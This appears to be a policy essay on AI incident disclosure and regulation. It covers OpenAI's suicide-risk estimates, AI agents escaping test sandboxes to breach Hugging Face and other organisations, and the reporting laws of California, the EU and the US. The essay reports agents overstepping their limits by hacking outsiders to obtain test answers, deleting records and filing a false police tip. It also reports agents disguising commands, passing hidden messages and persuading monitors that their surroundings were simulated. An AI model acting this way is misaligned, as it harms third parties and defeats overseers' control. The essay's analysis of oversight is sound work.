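No user of ChatGPT can tell how many other users are in danger. OpenAI can at least estimate it, and in October 2025 it published the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The post does not say how many users there are, but Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) gives more than 800 million a week. That makes

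0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

The 1.2 million figure is not a count of people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these people would have been suicidal anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. The estimate is more than a year old, from when GPT-5 was the default model, and OpenAI warned that the figures might change significantly as its methods and users changed.

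Suppose a university wanted to check the figure. It might recruit 10,000 weekly users who agreed to hand over a week of conversations. At OpenAI's rate, about fifteen of them would show signs of suicidal planning. A count of fifteen is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.25 per cent, or from roughly 700,000 to 2 million people. To get within a tenth of the true rate in either direction, the university would need

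1.96² × (1 − 0.0015) ÷ (0.0015 × 0.1²) ≈ 256,000 volunteers.

People in a crisis may also be the least willing to let a stranger read what they typed, and a larger sample would not correct the resulting bias.

Then somebody has to sort the conversations, and at this scale that means using a classifier. A classifier misses some real cases and flags some people wrongly, so the share of users it flags is

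share flagged = (true share × proportion of real cases caught) + (everyone else × proportion wrongly flagged).

Suppose 0.15 per cent of users are real cases and a classifier catches 80 per cent of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, it will flag 0.17 per cent of all users, which is close to the true share. If it wrongly flags one in 200, it will flag 0.62 per cent, about four times too many, and four in five of the flagged users will be false alarms. A classifier that correctly clears 99.5 per cent of ordinary users is therefore useless for estimating the true share unless its operator knows the error rate very precisely and corrects for it. To measure that rate, someone has to label a very large number of real conversations by hand.

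OpenAI acknowledges that a system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but its post does not give the rate of false positives or of missed cases. An official who suspected that the true figure was half or double 0.15 per cent would have had no evidence to support the suspicion.

OpenAI says that more than 170 outside clinicians supported the work, and that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 of its models' responses. The reviewers agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. But judging responses that OpenAI gave them is a different task from counting how many people needed such a response.

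The post is less informative about failures than about need. OpenAI estimates that its update cut the rate of answers that fell short of its own standards by 65 per cent in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it does not give the rate before or after. A 65 per cent reduction could be a fall from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 0.1 per cent to 0.035 per cent. If each of the 1.2 million people had received just one relevant answer, 42,000 of them would still have got a bad one in the first case and 420 in the second.

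OpenAI gives absolute scores for a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, in which the new model met the company's standards 91 per cent of the time and the previous one 77 per cent. But it chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

OpenAI can know that a ChatGPT user typed a suicide plan, but it usually cannot know whether the person carried it out. Hospitals and coroners know who was hurt, but they do not have the chats. A researcher would have to match the two sets of records to find out whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely across its users, and neither OpenAI nor a health ministry could do that alone.

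Still, publication gave outsiders an approximate number of people at risk. Before October 2025, they knew of individual tragedies and could only guess at the scale. They have no figure for how many people got a harmful answer or came to harm afterwards, much as a family told by the police only of an arrest does not know what happened to the prisoner.

### Events that nobody outside noticed

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. It went through 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real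 organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic informed the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything.

The incidents were serious enough that somebody might have been expected to notice. In the worst, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software from a model ran on fifteen outside computers. The public repository hosting this software automatically detected it as harmful and removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic still had to tell the repository's staff about the incident behind it.

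All three incidents occurred in tests built by Irregular, a security firm that several developers use. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. Irregular regarded the breaches as a single issue. Anthropic says that it alerted Irregular on 27 July and that neither company knew about the fault before Anthropic's search. Irregular therefore probably learned of the problem from one customer and then warned the others.

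The four developers, including Meta and Google, told the public separately, and Google went last. Google's Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, though they reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

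Until then, Google had been one of the few leading developers with no reported security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). In August, a careful reader of the news could reasonably have concluded that Google ran safer tests than its competitors. The disclosure model in the previous section predicts this mistake.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | What brought it to light |
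|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fourth Claude break-in | January 2026 | August | 9 September | Anthropic was gathering records for an outside reviewer |
| The first three Claude break-ins | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Gemini break-ins | May | By late July | Mid-September | A newspaper asked |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 9 October | Anthropic told the government |
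| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | Anthropic told the police and published a report |

In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before the company knew about the incidents. It published the first three six days after finding them, but the January break-in had been in its records for about seven months before anyone there recognised it. Google's delay after being told was much longer, about seven weeks. During either kind of delay, a company whose systems a model has entered does not know to change its passwords or check its own logs.

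OpenAI was also slow to notify a government. After discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

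### How far a willing developer can see

Anthropic found the January incident almost by accident. It had agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the first three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic staff found a set that the July search had missed. Anthropic says it had relied on an AI agent for that search because it wanted to disclose quickly. The company scanned the missed transcripts and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems.

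Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude read. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That search is far more thorough than any outsider could have made, and it deserves some trust, but it has two weaknesses. First, the conclusion covers only incidents as bad as the four, and within a few weeks Anthropic had found the visa applications and the false tip. Second, a Claude model did the reading. When Anthropic tested some new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had written so persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic does not say that the big search made the same error, but the Claude model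 may have been misled in the same way.

Anthropic also revised its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to training failures, since it had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It conceded that it had been wrong in July to treat the models' written reasoning as proof of what they believed.

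The reported damage also became more serious. The July report said that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. The September summary added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anyone who relied on the July report would have been wrong about both the cause and the damage, and nobody outside the developer except the victim could have corrected it. A developer that admits an event promptly may therefore describe the outcome poorly without meaning to hide anything. In Australia, OpenAI instead finished its investigation first, which kept the government waiting for a month.

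METR's agreement with Anthropic shows what an invited reviewer can get. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. That is far more than a Red Cross delegate got from the commandant at Dachau. The initial term is eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both sides must agree to an extension. METR's access therefore depends on Anthropic's consent, as the ICRC's access depended on Germany's.

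METR's request had nonetheless exposed one break-in before the investigation began. A company that has to hand over its files must first work out what is in them, and may find things it would never have looked for.

The public sees much less than METR does. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but not the others, saying in July that it needed to protect the organisations affected. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic's October report that covered the false tip, leaves out the organisations' names and some details of each case. Anthropic said it withheld this information to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems and because they had asked it to. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says that it notified every agency and that the real-world impact was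 minimal.

The public nevertheless knows about Philadelphia and the State Department because officials there talked to the press. Once a developer has told a victim about an incident, the developer is no longer the only source of information. The victim can search its own systems, complain in public or contradict the company's account, and the police in Philadelphia did complain. For the agencies that have said nothing, the only support for the claim of minimal impact is Anthropic's own statement.

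### What disclosure by choice can and cannot establish

Much of this evidence exists because companies looked for it and published what they found. Anthropic had not heard from any of its victims when it began to search, and it could have fixed the fault quietly with little risk of being found out. OpenAI had no competing estimate to respond to when it reported that over a million of its users might be suicidal. These disclosures also prompted others. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face led to Anthropic's search, which probably led Irregular to warn Google and Meta.

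Some events can come to light only through the developer. For example, a model may work around the limits its developer has put on one of its tools without affecting anyone else, so nobody outside the company can report it. According to Hoefer, federal guidance published in October 2026 counts significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls as incidents whether or not they affect anyone outside the company.

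Disclosed incidents are a poor guide to which developer is safest. Anthropic has disclosed the most incidents of the developers covered here, but it also describes the largest search for them. A developer that kept few logs and never read them would have no incidents to disclose. If regulators or customers ranked companies by how few incidents they had disclosed, they would reward the companies that searched least for them.

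It is also impossible to work out from this list how many incidents remain hidden. To estimate that, a regulator would need a second list that did not come from the developers, and would have to check how many incidents on one were missing from the other. The UK institute's tests supply a small part of such a list. Irregular may have held a larger part, since by late July it knew about breaches involving four of the biggest developers. An official who had asked Irregular then, and had got an answer, would have known about Gemini about seven weeks before the public did.

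## What developers must report and what officials can demand

A law can bring AI incidents to officials' attention by requiring developers to report them or by letting officials inspect. Reporting depends on the developer to notice what its model did, judge it serious enough to report, and describe it honestly. Inspection lets officials examine the records or test the model themselves, but they need a reason to look and some idea of what to ask for.

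In early December 2026 the main rules differed on both.

| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline | What officials can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | A new state office will assess developers |
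| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Documents and the models themselves |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days at most | Documents and systems, through national authorities |
| US federal measures | Nothing in general, though the White House calls for disclosure | "Immediately" | Nothing specific to AI, though companies have agreed to hire auditors |

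### How the Hugging Face breach came out

The best test of these rules is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

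Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had done it. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well they could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

Hugging Face therefore discovered the attack before OpenAI did, though only OpenAI could say where it came from. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and went public within a day, but it had missed earlier warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unauthorised internet access to 26 May and concedes that an internal team saw some of this activity in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance, and testing resumed. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers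 on 11 July.

At OpenAI's invitation, two private AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out the first outside investigation of the models' behaviour. According to METR (2026), three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, without pay from the company, and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned fixes. Redwood Research adds that the investigators could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact other non-public information.

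Even with this limited access, the researchers found things that no outsider could have found alone. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised a command as a different one, though only on a small scale. But the researchers had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew, the question a regulator would most want answered. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation. Members of Congress have also demanded records from OpenAI, "to little avail", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

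### California's threshold

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

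- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about. The model must contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by evading control.
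- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The developer must report an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state can be brief. It needs a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

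At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes OpenAI's evaluation. That is debatable, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking. Its agents disguised commands and sent each other unauthorised messages. A lawyer could argue that this was deception outside the exclusion, but would still have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law does not define how large an increase counts as material.

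SB 53 also does not cover suicides encouraged by chatbots, the harm for which families most often sue chatbot companies. If a chatbot encourages one user to kill himself, the developer has not obviously lost control of the model, and one death is far below the catastrophic level. Even if OpenAI learned that someone had died after discussing suicide plans with ChatGPT, the law would not require it to report the death.

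Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face could have used it. But the office only has to review reports from developers. Anyone who files a report must also explain why the incident qualifies, and the developer will often hold the evidence needed to do that.

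The law's best source of independent information is the developer's own staff. A developer may not punish employees who work on safety risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee sues and shows that speaking out probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to the person who raised one. These protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer without that responsibility who came across the agents' messages in May might have had to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

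SB 53 gives officials no power to demand logs, enter an office or test a model. Large developers send summaries of their own risk assessments to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no penalty for a smaller developer that fails to report.

The public learns even less than officials do. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services need only publish anonymised annual summaries, starting on 1 January 2027. If the first summary lists no incidents, the public won't be able to tell whether no incidents qualified or developers failed to report those that did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

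State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is not a neutral judge, and a yearly audit could easily have missed events that took place over a few weeks. But SB 1047 required audits by outsiders, whereas OpenAI could choose whether to admit METR. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants SB 53 to cover testing and training. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company would define an incident as conduct that could defeat an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, but not a false tip to the police or a visa application that nobody asked for.

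New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta note that they use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident, which no known breakout has clearly met. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said the law would create an oversight office in New York's financial regulator to assess large developers and report annually. Her office said the maximum penalties would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

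### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring and medical devices. It covers a wider range of harm than California does. Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, so a suicide that a chatbot helped cause could qualify.

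Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Most of these developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its safety chapter sets fixed deadlines, such as five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

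The provider of a high-risk system reports instead to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. It must report once it finds a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days. The deadline is shortened to ten days for a death and two days for the most serious cases. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the first report may be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate immediately. National authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Commission originally said this duty would start in August 2026, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

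For general-purpose models, the reporting duty applied from 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask it to withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

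That is a much larger threat than California's. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and thinks there is one chance in ten that officials will discover an incident it has concealed. The expected penalty for that violation in California is at most

0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000,

while in the EU it could reach

0.1 × 0.03 × $20,000,000,000 = $60,000,000.

The AI Office can test a model to see what it might do in future, but it needs the developer to hand over the logs to find out what the model did in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that a developer can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer. Officials can therefore punish a refusal without proving the harm behind it, but they must first realise that something is missing. They are also short of staff. The Next Web reported in August that the unit responsible had 36 people.

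### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Nobody was hurt, and the breach did not obviously cause serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. The Act also exempts some research and testing before a product goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report it, but they think the duty may not cover future incidents.

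The argument from the testing exemption is weaker because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the European Digital SME Alliance points out. An internal research model was mainly responsible, but Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. If the exemption covers a released model whenever its developer is testing it, a company could avoid reporting many of the most informative incidents.

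OpenAI was less forthcoming about other cases. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report after independent researchers said its agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry. News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which the agents used a German website as a message board. Euractiv wrote that it had not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesman confirmed a report but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported in time.

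The AI Office has begun to use its new powers. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. Officials asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that they also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings might open that month or in January, although some news reports already call this an investigation.

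The AI Office had known about the breach since the summer, but its questions show that it still lacked much of the information. It could follow up because it had received a report, and since August it has had the power to require an answer. California had received no report and had no power under SB 53 to ask for more information.

### What Washington asks for

No US federal law generally requires a developer to disclose that a model behaved dangerously. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes several rules that might apply in particular cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company misrepresents how safe its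 product is. A company may have no clear duty to tell anyone about alarming behaviour it finds in testing if no data leaked and the behaviour did not affect investors or consumers.

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents to the government. But at the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that they had found no federal law that clearly required such reports, so the demand had little legal force.

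Three federal agencies published more detailed guidance the same week, but it too is voluntary. Hoefer reports that it recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause of an incident and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. It also covers near misses, which are events that did not become incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with federal rules or guidance in place of the incident reports it requires, if the federal standards are at least as strict, so a federal system could eventually replace the state's.

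Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so auditors may start work before they know which standards to check against. The auditors may see more than METR did, but they will be contractors working on terms that the companies help set.

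Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
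- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that harm outsiders.

Requiring approval before release would shift the burden to the developer, which would lose sales if it withheld the evidence officials wanted. But the internal model behind the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, so that requirement alone would not have caught it. Of these proposals, resident evaluators come closest to independent access. They might have seen the agents' messages in May if they had been able to read the logs of training runs. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and none of the three bills had become law by early December.

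### Whether AI has an international monitor

No international body can inspect an AI developer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents, but its entries are limited by their reliance on news reports. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) states that the attackers stole no customer data, but KQED reported in the same week that it was still unclear whether they had. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its official view.

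Governments have started to discuss stronger measures. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera (2026) reports in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

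Germany admitted the Red Cross to prisoner-of-war camps largely because it wanted the Red Cross to visit its own captured soldiers. A similar bargain over AI would require the United States and China each to want inspectors in the other's laboratories enough to accept them in its own. Shared alerts are easier to agree on, but they depend on what developers choose to report.

### Proposals for better reporting

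Zaheed Kara wrote a policy brief for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, partly in response to the Hugging Face case. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) makes seven recommendations:

1. Require developers to report near misses as well as actual harm.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
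4. Make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have made the most difference to the timing. If OpenAI had had to report the unauthorised internet access within 15 days of noticing it in late May, officials would have heard by mid-June, roughly a month before the agents got into Hugging Face. That might not have prevented the attack, since California's office could have done little except read the report. With better tracing, Hugging Face would have known whose agents it was fighting. Independent investigators could have asked what OpenAI's managers knew, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.

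Reporting more incidents would cost more. METR's review took three people six days, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford, but a thorough inquiry would cost much more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. GovAI would limit the burden on companies by reserving independent investigations for serious cases. Governments would still need staff who could understand the findings, and an AI Office unit of 36 could not read many such reports closely.

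Officials might also receive far too many reports. Anthropic had to search millions of transcripts to find its four break-ins, and a rule that covered every sign of unexpected internet access would send officials a large number of harmless cases. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law for focusing on demonstrated risks and predicts that the reporting rules will give lawmakers the information they need to improve it.

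Over-reporting is a real danger, but California's reporting threshold is too high. Every breakout that has become public, including the most serious, fell below it. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results. A regulator could handle 44 reports. It could require an individual report when an agent crosses a security boundary or affects an outsider, and accept a periodic count of lesser events.

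Detailed reports could also leak and help attackers. A useful account of the Hugging Face breach, for example, would explain previously unknown flaws in widely used software. SB 53 limits access to sensitive reports and exempts them from public records requests, but this makes it harder for the public to check whether officials are doing their job, and harder to share lessons across the industry, as GovAI wants. A developer can reduce this conflict by telling regulators and the software's maker immediately, and everyone else after the maker has fixed the flaw. OpenAI reported the main flaw to the maker, but within weeks it also published some details of how the agents escaped, so not everything needs to stay secret for long.

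The hardest objection to answer is that a company required to report only what it discovers has a reason not to investigate. Hoefer notes that a candid report may record exactly what engineers knew and when, which would help anyone suing the company. A safe harbour would help, but if it were too broad, people harmed by a model might lose a legitimate claim. GovAI proposes only to pilot the idea, which seems right while nobody knows how companies would respond. The protection could cover prompt reporting and cooperation while leaving victims free to sue over the harm itself.

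A rule on preserving data would deal with the same problem without giving up any claims. A developer with poor logs can plausibly say that it has nothing to report. SB 53 requires developers to keep the full text of documents they publish with redactions, but not the logs of what their agents did. If the law required them to keep those logs for several years, officials with the power to inspect could read them even if the developer chose not to.

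## Where a private firm differs from a state

The argument from the Night and Fog decree to AI developers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The German state alone knew what had become of the people it arrested.
2. Without that knowledge, no monitor could establish that Germany had broken a rule.
3. A frontier developer alone holds its incident data.
4. A developer that withholds its incident data therefore defeats regulators in the same way.

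For the most part, only the German state knew where a Night and Fog (NN) prisoner was or whether he was alive. A few parcels reached NN prisoners at Natzweiler, and the Justice Ministry sometimes knew no more than the families did, but nobody outside the police could reliably find out.

A monitor could establish a breach without knowing the outcomes. The secret removals were already hard to reconcile with the Hague Regulations, and the Red Cross knew about them by September 1942. But without the outcomes, a monitor cannot show what happened to each person or how many people there were, even though it may be able to condemn the practice.

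For some harms, the developer is not the only one with the evidence. Hugging Face found the intruders in its own servers, and a chatbot user can keep a copy of a conversation. But only OpenAI can count how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning, and the victims of the first break-ins by Anthropic's models didn't know about them until Anthropic told them.

Even if a developer held all the evidence, the conclusion would follow only if the regulator could not force the developer to hand it over. The Red Cross could not force Germany to do anything, but a company is, at least in theory, much less able than a state to refuse.

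### What a government can do to a company

A company operates inside a state that can subpoena its records, search its offices, withdraw its licences and prosecute its executives. Nobody could do any of this to the Gestapo until Germany lost the war. This is the strongest reason to doubt the analogy, but it applies only where the officials responsible have such powers. California's emergency office has none of them under SB 53. American developers also need no federal permit to release a model, so the federal government cannot withdraw one as a penalty.

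Employees can resign or report their employer, and the more of them know a secret, the likelier it is to get out. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of going to the authorities, and that they all decide independently. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one of them will do so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If only ten people know, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 10 per cent. This would be true if they decided independently, but colleagues take cues from one another, so a large group may stay silent together.

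Victims can sue a company and obtain its internal documents before trial, which no NN prisoner's wife could do. But victims must first know that they were harmed and who was responsible. A company can also settle, which compensates the victim but may end the search for documents.

A company usually does not intend the harm its AI causes, and unlike Keitel, it gains nothing from a frightened public. It therefore has its own reasons to fix the fault, which makes it easier to work with. But it also has a reason to hide the harm, because its reputation is safest if nobody notices.

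When an incident goes unnoticed, a regulator may be worse off than the Red Cross was. The families of Night and Fog prisoners wrote letters asking where the prisoners were. If an AI model copies a database and the owner never finds out, nobody inquires, and a regulator with the power to demand any of the firm's documents would not know which to request.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors mostly owned, gave regulators an incomplete account of a publicly known accident. At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars, reported in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, travelling about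 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour.

Cruise knew about the dragging within hours. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, reconstructed the night in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with state regulators. A contractor at the scene saw blood and pieces of skin two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. At 3.45 a.m. a senior engineer posted on a company channel that the car had moved with the woman under it. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that morning, and it was described as "the biggest issue" in notes from one preparatory meeting.

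The employees who gave the briefings did not bring it up. They planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. In three of the meetings a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full, and nobody told them what they had missed.

| Who | What Cruise gave them on 3 October | When they had the full video or account |
|---|---|---|
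| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, with no technical problems | 3 October |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator | A faulty showing, then a copy of the video | Video on 3 October, accurate written report on 3 November |
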